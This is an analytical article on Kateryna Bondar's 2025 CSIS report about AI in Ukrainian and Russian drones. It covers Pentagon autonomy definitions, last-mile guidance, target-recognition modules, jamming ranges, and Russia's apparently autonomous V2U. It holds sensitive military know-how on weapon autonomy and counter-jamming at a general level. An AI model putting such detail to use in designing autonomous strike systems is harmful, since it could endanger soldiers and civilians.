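# Bondar's 2025 CSIS report on AI and autonomous warfare in Ukraine

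## What the report is and what it means by autonomy

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* is a report by Kateryna Bondar on how Ukraine uses artificial intelligence (AI) in drones and other military systems in its war with Russia. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published it on 6 March 2025. Bondar found that Ukraine's military wants machines to replace soldiers in direct combat, but that fully autonomous warfare remains an aspiration. In the field, AI handles separate tasks, such as picking out a tank in drone footage or steering a drone over the last stretch to its target, while people decide whom to strike.

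Bondar was a fellow at CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center when the report came out. She had earlier advised the government of Ukraine, where, according to her CSIS biography, she was responsible for reforms in defence, the financial sector and innovation. She told Scott Nover of the news outlet GZERO, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that her motive was to set out objectively how AI was being used in Ukraine. Her contacts in the Ukrainian military were pleased that foreigners thought the country so advanced, but told her that "we're so far from real killer robots and AI wars". The first report in her series, *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* (2024), had already described AI's role as mainly supportive and its use as largely experimental.

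### The evidence

Bondar says she drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She gives no exact count and does not explain how she chose the interviewees. She also presents 11 case studies: five on intelligence gathering, two on target recognition and four on navigation. Most cover a single product and rely on its maker's account.

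Interviews like these are good evidence of what officers want, how engineers intend a product to work, and what words people use, but much weaker evidence of how well the products perform. A manufacturer has something to sell, an officer may know only one stretch of the front, and Bondar publishes no test data or mission logs that would let a reader check what either says. For example, Oleksiy Teplukhin, the founder of Griselda, a program that sifts intercepted Russian conversations, estimated that it cuts the human labour involved by 99 percent. Bondar attributes the number to him in the body of the report but states it as fact in her executive summary.

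Bondar's central finding, that full autonomy had not arrived, is better supported. Companies that sell autonomy have an incentive to exaggerate it, yet they told her they had not fully achieved it. If the finding is wrong, secrecy is the more likely reason. Ukrainian officials refused to comment on the technology in their long-range strike drones, so a more capable system could have existed without her knowledge.

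CSIS states that general support to the institution made the report possible and that no direct sponsorship contributed, so no drone company commissioned it. CSIS does not name its general donors in the statement, so it is unclear whether they include drone companies.

### Unmanned, automated, autonomous

An unmanned system is a vehicle or aircraft with no person aboard. A person usually steers it from a distance by radio, but the term also covers systems steered in other ways.

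An automated system carries out steps that people programmed in advance. Some Ukrainian drones, for instance, have a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction while the drone crosses a jammed area, but does not work out where the drone should go.

Bondar takes her definition of autonomy from the US military, which calls a system autonomous if it can accomplish its objectives independently, or with minimal oversight, in complex and unpredictable environments. People set the goal, and the system decides how to reach it.

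The definition of an autonomous weapon system is more specific and comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which has been Pentagon policy since 2012. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. The 2012 text, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, had "a human operator". The current version, from January 2023, drops the word "human", but the test is still whether a person or the machine selects the target.

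Bondar treats autonomous weapons as a subset of autonomous systems, though the two definitions do not fit together perfectly. A crude device that attacked the first warm object it detected would meet the directive's definition, because it would select and engage a target without an operator, but it could not handle a complex environment. A reconnaissance drone could be highly autonomous, planning its own route through jamming and bad weather, without being a weapon. This is partly why Bondar uses the broad concept of autonomy instead of covering only weapons that meet the directive's definition.

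The directive defines two further categories that matter for Ukraine. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Many homing missiles are in this category. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects targets itself while a person watches and can override it, and the directive still counts it as an autonomous weapon.

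Contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires a senior review of proposed autonomous weapons, with some exemptions, and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase it does not define. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, cites a 2016 statement to the United Nations in which the United States explained that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. There is also no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

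When Bondar wrote in early 2025, neither Ukraine's laws nor its official policy defined "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system". The Ministry of Digital Transformation had issued a white paper on AI, but it had no legal force. Bondar told Nover that it called for complying with international law while leaving military AI unrestricted. Ukraine may have passed legislation since then.

Ukrainian soldiers and officials often used "autonomous" to mean "unmanned", or to describe a machine with one or two automatic functions. This makes their statements easy to misread. An announcement that a brigade has received autonomous drones might refer to aircraft that a pilot steers by hand from take-off to impact.

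### Three drones

The most common Ukrainian strike weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft whose pilot watches a live feed from its camera. The basic version is unmanned but not autonomous. The pilot finds the target, or receives it from someone else, and flies the drone into it. Without the radio link, the drone is useless. It doesn't save much labour either. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people behind a single FPV strike, including the pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides on the attack.

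With what developers call last-mile guidance, the pilot sees a truck on the screen and flips a switch, and a small onboard computer flies the drone the rest of the way. The software follows the truck if it moves, corrects for wind, and keeps going if jamming cuts the link. The pilot hands over the flying, but the software cannot look for a different truck or judge whether this one should be attacked. Bondar defines autonomy by the whole process of finding, selecting and engaging a target, so she counts this drone as only partly autonomous because a person found and selected the truck. Under the directive, it is a semi-autonomous weapon because it attacks only what the operator chose.

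Bondar is inconsistent on this point. In her case study of VGI-9, a widely used guidance system, she calls a drone fitted with it "semiautonomous" and a few paragraphs later describes a "fully autonomous strike", by which she means only that the pilot makes no corrections after locking on. Elsewhere she writes that a drone with last-mile guidance proceeds "without a human in the loop". Having a human in the loop usually means that a person must approve a strike or can stop it. The pilot of this drone has approved the strike but cannot call it off once the link is lost.

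A drone that searches an area, selects a vehicle by itself and attacks it is an autonomous weapon system under the directive, even if a supervisor can abort the attack. Bondar uses "human in the loop" loosely enough to include such a supervisor when she writes that Ukrainian forces envisage operators who can override autonomous weapons. A military could keep a human in the loop in this sense and still field weapons that choose their own targets.

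A guided drone is technically close to one that selects its own targets. Bondar told Nover that a drone with one chip for recognising targets and another for flying itself could already find something and attack it. Ukrainian forces did not allow this, because the software still made too many mistakes. The line between partial autonomy and an autonomous weapon was therefore partly a rule about how to use the equipment, and a rule can be changed much faster than a new machine can be built. Bondar's summary says that autonomy is not yet present on the battlefield, but her description of the systems is less absolute, saying that they "typically" do not perform the whole process.

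The American categories also have a grey area. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. This looks semi-autonomous, since people selected a specific group. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is no longer clear that a human selected what they hit. The directive does not specify how narrowly an operator must define a target group.

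### Software as a weapon, and the revision of the directive

The Pentagon could settle such questions when it updates Directive 3000.09. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, to keep up with rapidly changing AI. His order, National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM-11, requires new systems to respect the chain of command but does not call for a new definition of an autonomous weapon.

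Bondar and Mande argued that the update would matter only if it included one. They wrote that people still picture an autonomous weapon as the thing that flies and explodes, while the decision to strike is moving into the software that directs it. For example, a command program might combine feeds from many sensors, pick out an enemy gun and send the nearest drone to destroy it. Reviewers who examined only the drone would find no autonomous weapon, because it went where the program sent it, even though no person chose the target.

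To fix this, Bondar proposes counting any agent as an autonomous weapon system if, after someone activates it, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from a person. It would not matter whether the agent sits inside a munition or is software that commands munitions. In Bondar's view, this follows the directive's own logic, since its test has always concerned the human role and never what the weapon is made of. Bondar also cites the memorandum, which treats AI as a stack of technologies and calls for the AI systems themselves to be controllable. Bondar expects software of this kind to act "soon" without a human operator, but people currently use the main example, the Ukrainian battlefield software Delta, to share a digital map and coordinate drones on it.

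Tan's article does not mention their proposal, but it supports the objection that the existing definitions are sound and that the Pentagon should clarify them, not rebuild them. Tan shares much of the worry, since AI already advises on steps before and after a weapon fires, and autonomy may come to reside in a network more than in any one weapon. But Tan would address this by stating how the current categories apply to AI agents and by defining the limits of a target group more precisely.

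Tan has the stronger argument on this narrow question. If the test already depends on who selects the target, the Pentagon can apply it to command software by stating that such software is covered. Bondar and Mande also broaden their own proposal when they add that the directive would cover any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill". A program that sorts intelligence reports for an analyst can lead to a kill, even though it doesn't select or engage targets. Under that reading, a review process meant for a small class of weapons would have to cover much of the military's software. Their formal definition is narrower and avoids this problem.

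The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. That week *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argued that building human control into the systems was a harder problem for the Pentagon than definition. The Pentagon appears not to have published a revised directive by early December, though it may have finished one, so the January 2023 text remains the one to use.

Even that text causes confusion at the Pentagon. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), NOTUS quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". An earlier CSIS explainer, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, had corrected this belief about the 2012 version, which did not require a human in the loop or use the phrase.

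In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process and its human-judgement rule into law. According to Xiaodon Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. If Congress enacts those terms, they will bind the Pentagon even if it revises the directive.

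## Ukraine's aim of unmanned combat and the human decision to strike

The Ukrainian officers and manufacturers Bondar interviewed largely agreed that machines should do the fighting at the front while people stay somewhere safer. They argued that Russia has far more soldiers, while Ukraine is short of people and of the resources and time to train them. Ukraine's soldiers also get tired, suffer in bad weather and under stress, and cannot process all the data that drones and other sensors send back. Bondar calls removing them from direct combat "an existential necessity."

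Bondar does not clearly separate remote control from autonomy, though the argument supports each for different reasons. A remotely steered drone takes its pilot out of the line of fire and needs no AI. But the pilot still gets tired, and each strike needs a small team. Only a machine that does more of the work itself helps with fatigue, data handling and the shortage of people. By early 2025 Ukraine had gone much further with remote control than with autonomy. Bondar told Nover that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military, put the share of strikes carried out with drones at about 80 percent.

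### Steps without a written strategy

In Bondar's account, this consensus among commanders already guides what the military buys, which software it deploys and how it fits unmanned systems into its forces, although nobody has written it into a strategy. Manufacturers have also worked without a formal plan, reacting to Russian moves, the market and export controls, especially China's ban on selling key drone and electronic components to Ukraine.

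An unwritten strategy has no deadlines, no budget, and no standard for how reliable a machine must be before it may choose a target. The sequence of steps in the report is Bondar's summary of many conversations, so it is better evidence of the direction officers wanted to take than of any commitment to complete those steps.

The military's first step is to join drones and artillery in a single kill chain, the sequence from spotting a target to destroying it. Kateryna Mykhalko, who directs the manufacturers' association Tech Force in UA, told Bondar how this would work. Reconnaissance drones find and track small targets, and small strike drones attack them. These attacks exhaust the defences of a larger, more important target, which artillery then hits. This mainly requires a common command system, in which people can still make every decision.

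Next come operations that unmanned systems carry out alone, which Ukraine had begun to try by the end of 2024.

Ukraine's long-term aim is much wider autonomy. AI would merge data from many sources into a live picture of the battlefield that every autonomous system could use. Machines would handle everything from gathering intelligence to preparing an attack, and people would decide only whether to strike. Bondar told Nover that she expected aerial drones and ground robots to work out together how to carry out a mission in the near future, rather than swarms of thousands of drones. Even this was some way off in early 2025. Sensors malfunctioned in harsh weather, and software struggled to follow fast-moving or camouflaged targets.

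### The attack near Lyptsi

In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The robots, some armed with machine guns, cleared mines and fired on the Russians while the drones supported them from the air. The attack destroyed the positions, and the surviving robots returned behind Ukrainian lines. Bondar describes the attack as the first fully unmanned operation.

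The operation was unmanned but not autonomous, because people steered the machines by remote control, with nobody aboard or fighting beside them. In an autonomous version, a commander would order the machines to clear the position, and they would find the route, the mines and the defenders themselves. Ukraine was not close to this on the ground. Bondar reports that Ukrainian companies had largely not explored autonomous navigation for ground vehicles.

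The attack is good evidence that Ukraine could coordinate machines on the ground and in the air without putting infantry at risk, but weaker evidence that machines can replace infantry. Bondar does not say how many robots Ukraine lost, how strong the Russian defence was or how many people operated the machines. If each machine needed two or three people, an attack with 40 machines would have occupied about 100 people, roughly an infantry company. The robots also withdrew afterwards, and armies usually need soldiers to hold the ground they take.

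### Why people kept the decision to strike

Bondar seems to give two different reasons for the absence of autonomous weapons. In the report, the main reason is that the technology, particularly AI, was not advanced enough. But she told Nover that engineers could already have built such a weapon, and that Ukrainian forces held back because the software too often marked non-targets as targets.

In one case, the software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the mistake concluded that they could not delegate such decisions to a machine. Every branch of the military Bondar spoke to, including the one responsible for long-range strikes, told her it did not yet trust the technology.

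The two explanations are compatible if "not ready" means "not reliable enough" rather than "impossible to build". Most of what a drone sees is not a target, so even software with a low error rate can be useful to a pilot but too unreliable to decide on strikes alone. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 200 objects, two of which are Russian vehicles. If the software recognises both but also wrongly marks 1 percent of the rest, it produces about two false alarms, and about half of its alerts are wrong. A pilot who checks each alert loses a few seconds on a false one. If nobody checks, a false alarm wastes a drone and may kill a Ukrainian soldier or a civilian.

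Bondar told Nover that Ukraine did not put ethical questions first and that keeping a human in the loop was "more like a safety measure". In the report, she writes more diplomatically that current practice keeps "critical ethical and strategic judgments" under human control. The interview is probably closer to how officers reasoned, since they had a concrete mistake to worry about and no Ukrainian regulation limited military AI.

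Someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill will still think so if the machine never makes a mistake, whereas a safety objection weakens as the software improves. The safety objection is also weaker where no Ukrainian soldiers are nearby, or where jamming would otherwise make the attack fail. Bondar expects people to stay involved in the decisions with the highest stakes, but her evidence gives little support for this. If commanders withhold permission only because the software makes too many mistakes, better software should lead them to grant it.

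Some Ukrainians may have let drones strike without a human choosing the targets before the CSIS report came out. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers in a field near Bakhmut. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. Once his side had picked an area and launched the drones, he said, "we know everything will be dead" there. This account comes from a manufacturer, and the coverage Castellanos-Jankiewicz links to describes a one-time test. A single test is compatible with Bondar's claim that Ukrainian forces did not allow such attacks as a rule, but not with the claim that no autonomous weapons were used. It also suggests that forces could avoid the false-positive problem by sending drones where everyone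 is an enemy, though this works only if commanders are right about who is there.

### Russia's V2U

Bondar's statement that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" covered both sides of the war. About a year later, in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), she concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat.

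The V2U is a small aircraft with a range of 40 to 60 kilometres and a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. It carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a compact computer for running AI, which reportedly uses an image-recognition model called YOLOv5 to search for targets. A laser altimeter and stored flight profiles of the terrain let it fly low without GPS. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, through which an operator could have stayed in contact. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link, so there was no control signal to jam and an operator could not call off an attack.

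The missing modem alone doesn't show that the V2U is autonomous, because a missile that flies to preset coordinates doesn't need one either. The case for autonomy also depends on how the V2U behaves. Bondar cites a reported attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. This looks like machines choosing a target, but V2Us still had modems in the following two months, so an operator might have redirected the group. Bondar does not discuss this possibility. Her best behavioural evidence therefore comes from a period when human control was still possible, months before her best hardware evidence.

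The evidence for swarming is weaker still. Groups of six or seven V2Us appear to fly in formation, and Bondar suggests that they recognise one another by markings painted on their wings. She says she cannot confirm this inference.

Bondar does not accept every such claim. The Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero credited its Lancet drone with hitting fast-moving targets, including a Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in footage of that strike suggested a human pilot. Her scepticism makes her judgement on the V2U more credible, although much of the evidence comes from Ukraine, a party to the war.

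If Bondar is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. She reports that it recognises vehicles and human activity by contrast, shape and motion, so it would have little basis for telling a military lorry from a civilian one. She writes that Russia kept developing it despite civilian casualties. It may therefore be the kind of weapon that Ukrainian officers had rejected, fielded partly because Russia tolerated mistakes that they would not. Hardware was not much of an obstacle, since the 705 components relevant to AI that Bondar identified in Russian unmanned systems were mostly ordinary commercial electronics. American companies accounted for 57 percent of the processors.

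Bondar's next publication, a mid-2026 CSIS paper written with Mande, confuses the matter. They write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means aboard the drone. But in the next sentence they call the V2U "fully autonomous", and later they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems".

Bondar and Mande seem to be using two standards. By end-to-end autonomy they mean that a person only sets the goal. The machine then works out a route, follows it without GPS, locates and identifies the target, and decides how to attack. The directive's definition is less demanding, so a drone could meet it without having end-to-end autonomy. But they do not explain the difference, and "fully autonomous" is a poor name for a drone that lacks full autonomy. They also drop the word "likely" from the April report. Their paper urges the United States to start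 experimenting with autonomy now, and a fully autonomous Russian drone makes that seem more urgent.

Bondar's March 2025 finding can still hold if autonomy means managing a whole mission in complex surroundings, but it was probably out of date by autumn 2025 if autonomy means selecting and attacking targets without a person.

A strike in July 2026 strengthens that conclusion. A Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone carried an experimental autonomous targeting system. In the standard Molniya that Bondar describes, the software only follows a target that an operator has locked on to. Autonomous targeting on the Molniya matters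 because Russia already makes this cheap foam and plywood aircraft in large numbers, with about 2,200 launches of one model reported for September 2025 alone.

Evidence that Ukraine regularly uses such weapons is thinner. Cory Alpert's opinion article in The Straits Times, *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), describes Ukrainian strikes in June 2026 with "autonomous Hornet drones" that locked on to targets without human intervention. This could also describe last-mile guidance, since Alpert does not make clear whether a pilot chose the targets.

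### What Ukrainian leaders and their critics said in 2026

Ukrainian defence officials have mostly talked about speed. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's new AI centre, told AP in the spring of 2026 that "we need to be faster than the enemy in decision-making" and that AI was a matter of survival. In June, according to AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026), a senior official predicted that AI systems would form unified networks that speed up battlefield decisions. Neither statement is a proposal to let machines decide whom to strike. But human approval takes time, so a military that wants faster decisions has a reason to require fewer approvals.

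President Volodymyr Zelenskyy presented the same trend as a danger. On 23 September 2026, he told the UN General Assembly there was a real likelihood that AI, and not only people, would begin to decide what happens on the battlefield as early as the following year. ZN.UA's *Зеленський* quotes him in Ukrainian as saying that the world needed peace before that happened.

His warning was more specific than the one he had given at the previous year's assembly. Michigan Public's *Ukraine issues a stark warning about a global arms race and AI war* (2025) quoted him as saying then that it was "only a matter of time, not much" before fully autonomous drones targeted people. He had also called for international rules on AI in weapons.

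Zelenskyy gave the new date while arguing for an end to the war, so it should not be read as a technical forecast. His wording is also milder than some of the coverage. He described AI deciding alongside people, whereas *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports a warning that AI could "lead" battlefield decisions.

Valeriy Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former top commander, also named 2027, but as the year by which Ukraine had to win the race for full autonomy, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. The two positions are compatible, since a government can fear a weapon and still want it before its enemy has it.

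That competition worries Amy McAuliffe, a weapons-technology expert at the University of Notre Dame. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) considers it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on a battlefield within a few years. She fears that the incentives to use them will push aside human decisions about how to keep force proportionate, spare non-combatants and limit collateral damage.

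Fewer false positives would not fully address her concern. Software might correctly identify a tank parked beside a block of flats, but someone must still judge whether destroying it justifies the likely harm to the residents. If Ukraine tests only whether the software recognises targets correctly, a drone could pass without being able to make that judgement.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes the related legal argument that international law governs human decisions and does not fit weapons that select targets themselves. He wrote days before states were due to meet in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that operate without people, while some experts argue that they are safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). Whether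 they are safer depends partly on how often they hit the wrong target compared with human pilots, and neither army appears to have published figures for that comparison.

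## What AI does in Ukrainian drones and intelligence systems

Bondar's CSIS report covers the three main functions for which Ukrainian forces used AI by early 2025. Intelligence software sorts video, sound and text from the battlefield. Target-recognition software picks out vehicles and people in a drone's camera feed. Navigation software keeps a drone on course when jamming cuts off its pilot or GPS. It can also fly the drone into a target the pilot has chosen.

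### Why companies sell AI in modules

Recognition and navigation software has to run on the drone itself. Ukrainian companies usually sell it as a module, which is a chip with the software installed and sometimes its own camera. The module is usually smaller than a bar of soap. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the transcript of a public event, Bondar explains that the chip analyses the video on board, so the pilot sees a picture the software has already interpreted.

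Ukraine fields around 400 types of drones, according to Bondar and Mande's 2026 CSIS paper. A separate guidance module can go into FPV drones of several sizes, a fixed-wing drone, or a gun turret on a ground robot, so a company can sell it to more buyers than if it built guidance into one aircraft. A small company can also work on a single problem and improve its software without redesigning a drone. The military has encouraged the use of modules by starting to register them as separate products, which makes them easier to buy in bulk.

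ZIR System needs several weeks to a month to adapt its recognition kit to a new type of drone. Some guidance systems also require the manufacturer to replace an analogue camera with a digital one.

Bondar also argues that encrypted software protects Ukraine's lead, because Russia can copy hardware within weeks but would struggle to reverse engineer the code. This is probably true of individual products, but the argument is weaker for the overall lead, since Russia can write its own software or adapt a model that anyone can download, as it reportedly did for the V2U.

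### The Avengers dataset

Recognition software learns from labelled examples, such as images in which a person has marked a tank and noted its type. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, no commercial product could classify Russian equipment in drone footage. A group of volunteers began building one and later became the Avengers team within the Defence Ministry's Delta project.

The team trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads, when Russian columns were driving across much of Ukraine. After the Russians retreated from the north, far fewer of their vehicles passed the cameras, and the models became less useful. Drone footage was a different problem because the height, angle and resolution kept changing, and a vehicle might take up only a small part of the picture.

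Avengers then concentrated on the data. Volunteers and private companies helped label it, following common rules on matters such as image resolution and season. The team calls the result a "universal military data set" and can filter it into smaller sets for particular purposes.

The team also built a validation set that shares no images with the first set. This matters because a model can do well on images it has already seen by relying on irrelevant details, such as the field a tank was standing in. For a model meant to detect a particular Russian tank, the validation set includes the tank in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind an anti-drone net. Developers use it to measure how often the model misses the tank or marks something else as the tank. Bondar publishes no scores from these tests, although they would be better evidence than most of the manufacturers' figures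 she includes.

Companies that pass the ministry's vetting can train their own models on the data. A drone maker can request footage that matches its drone's altitude and camera type, then train its software inside the ministry's protected environment, so the ministry doesn't have to hand over sensitive material.

### Why the models are small

Avengers and its partners train many small models, each for a particular kind of footage, instead of a single general model. Bondar reports that the small models have been much more accurate on drone footage, though she gives no figures for the difference.

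Small models can also process live video on cheap chips because they need less memory and fewer calculations per frame. Video runs at 30 or more frames a second, so the software has at most about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. The low price matters because each strike destroys the computer along with the drone. Developers can also retrain a small model quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage.

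A specialised model may fail when conditions change, as the road-camera models did. Someone then has to notice the failure, collect new footage and update the software on drones already with their units.

### Delta, Zvook and Griselda

Much of the intelligence ends up in Delta, the military's shared digital map. According to Bondar and Mande, Delta began in 2016 as a map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas, and it later gained tools for keeping drones out of each other's way, telling friend from foe, streaming video and sending secure messages. The military's sources produce tens of terabytes of data a day. Commanders and many ordinary soldiers use a phone or tablet to see the enemy positions and movements drawn from that data.

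In VEZHA, Delta's video-streaming tool, AI mostly prioritizes footage for people to watch. It moves footage of fighting or large troop movements up the queue and footage of empty fields down. When Bondar wrote, people still did most of the identifying and logging. The team reserved its limited computing power for the footage people find hardest to interpret, such as low-resolution video from high altitude.

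Zvook is a network of listening stations that detects low-flying drones and missiles, which radar can miss. Each station costs about $500 and uses microphones and a curved dish to gather sound. The software filters out cars, birds and voices, then classifies possible threats, for instance as a helicopter or a cruise missile. Newer stations can also determine a sound's direction, so several together can calculate the target's position, course and speed. A detection typically reaches Delta within 12 seconds. Ukraine can therefore keep many radars off until Zvook detects something, which makes the radars harder for Russia to find.

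Bondar gives Zvook's range as 4.8 kilometres for drones and 6.9 for cruise missiles. A missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour would cover about 2.7 kilometres in those 12 seconds, so the warning is most useful to air defences further along its path. The network covered roughly 20,000 square kilometres, about 3 percent of Ukraine. Bondar reports a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent without saying what it is a percentage of. The system is very reliable if 1.6 percent of its alerts are false, but it could produce a great many false alarms if it mistakes 1.6 percent of all harmless sounds for threats.

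Griselda does similar work on text and speech. It transcribes intercepted Russian conversations, reads soldiers' group chats, extracts names, places and equipment, and links related reports. The findings appear in Delta, and a drone operator can send a drone to check them. Its founder estimated that it saves 99 percent of the labour, but that figure doesn't measure how often the program gets place names or slang wrong.

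### Recognising a target

Automatic target recognition works in three steps. Detection finds something of interest in the camera image, classification gives it a likely label, such as "truck" or "person", and tracking follows it from frame to frame and estimates where it is heading.

ZIR System's module runs on the drone and can recognise, lock on to and engage targets. The company trained its model on open-source data, with labels including infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks. According to Bondar's case study, the module locks on to a target from 1 kilometre away, can engage vehicles moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour, and has a precision of roughly 90 centimetres. She cites no independent tests of these figures.

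A correct label doesn't show whether something is a lawful target, or even which side it belongs to. Soldiers travel in civilian cars, and both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles. Software could therefore identify the type of vehicle correctly but pick out a Ukrainian one, and in ordinary use the pilot has to catch that mistake.

Recognition range had grown from about 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. Recognising targets at these longer distances is much harder because they cover far fewer pixels. Through the same camera, a tank at 1 kilometre covers about one-eleventh as many pixels as at 300 metres, and at 2 kilometres about one forty-fourth.

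The range is often shorter in real conditions because fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the image, and towns are full of objects that confuse both software and trained operators. Thermal cameras help at night, but their supply is a problem. A spokeswoman for the drone-software company The Fourth Law described dependence on Chinese components as critical, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026). The company plans to release its first products with its own thermal sensors in 2027.

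Both armies also use inflatable tanks, fake artillery and elaborate camouflage. Bondar is inconsistent about how well AI handles these. In her summary, she says the software counters decoys and camouflage that can fool the human eye, but in her chapter on recognition she lists them among the most pressing problems for both software and people. These claims can both be true at different times, because a model trained on a particular decoy may spot it better than a tired pilot until the enemy builds a different one.

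Bondar also describes AI that ranks targets by threat and advises the operator which to attack first, but this was largely a future capability. Later in the chapter, she writes that the systems then in use were limited to "basic object recognition and tracking".

### A guided strike, step by step

Last-mile guidance is the navigation software that matters most at the front. The products Bondar describes include VGI-9 and a module from The Fourth Law that costs about $50 to $100.

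A strike with either one begins like any other FPV mission, with the pilot deciding where to look. VGI-9 enlarges part of the picture to make identification easier and warns the pilot when the radio link is deteriorating. If the link fails on the way, cruise control can carry the drone through the jammed area, but the pilot still has to find a target on the other side.

When a truck appears on the screen, the pilot judges whether it is Russian and worth attacking, then locks on. In The Fourth Law's demonstration for CSIS, a red square then appeared around the truck. One algorithm followed the truck while another controlled the drone, and a neural network kept refining the truck's outline. In The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*, the company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said that simpler systems follow a patch of pixels, which may no longer be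 at the centre of the vehicle as the drone gets closer. His software identifies the edges of the vehicle and aims for the middle.

During the final approach, the software steers the drone, though a VGI-9 pilot who still has a connection can make small corrections, for example to aim at a tank's thinner armour.

The procedure had changed little by late 2026. In a test Kakissis watched in a field outside Kyiv, a pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. Once the system locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car. A member of the company's test team said humans select the target.

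### Why the drone can finish without a signal

After lock-on, the drone no longer needs input from its pilot, because the camera and the computer that turns its images into steering commands are both on board. Radio jamming can block the pilot's commands without affecting the camera's view of the target.

The portable jammers that Russian forces place around valuable equipment work within about 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot who locks on from further away can hand over control to the drone's software before the link fails. Recognition that worked only at 300 metres would leave very little margin. The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module flies the last 500 metres, and Resilience Media notes that jammers at the target usually take effect within that distance.

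The same software also helps when nobody is jamming, because a low-flying drone can lose its signal behind a hill or building. Bondar also reports delays of two to three seconds between drone and pilot. In that time, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres. An onboard computer avoids most of that delay.

Ukrainian developers also counter jamming by connecting drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cable. At the CSIS event, Bondar called this a much simpler solution than AI. Manufacturers claimed ranges of up to 40 or 50 kilometres. The cable's weight reduces the drone's payload, but the picture is better. The pilot also stays in control to the end, which is a considerable advantage for anyone worried about strikes that nobody can call off.

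### Why a hit may not be enough

Drone operators expect guided drones to land within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily at its weakest point. VGI-9 can disable a tank, but it cannot guarantee a hit where it would destroy the tank.

A tank is several metres long and its armour varies greatly in thickness, so a drone that comes within 90 centimetres of its aiming point may hit a vulnerable spot or a heavily protected one. Aiming for the middle of the vehicle makes a miss less likely, but the middle may not be the best place to hit. A skilled pilot with a clear picture can choose a better spot, which is why VGI-9's small corrections are useful and why losing the link is still a disadvantage.

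### The Lyutyi and long-range navigation

The Lyutyi, a long-range drone that Ukraine uses against targets deep inside Russia, can fly parts of its route by itself, but its final approach was mainly manual when Bondar wrote. This is almost the reverse of a guided FPV drone, which a pilot flies toward the target before software guides the final approach.

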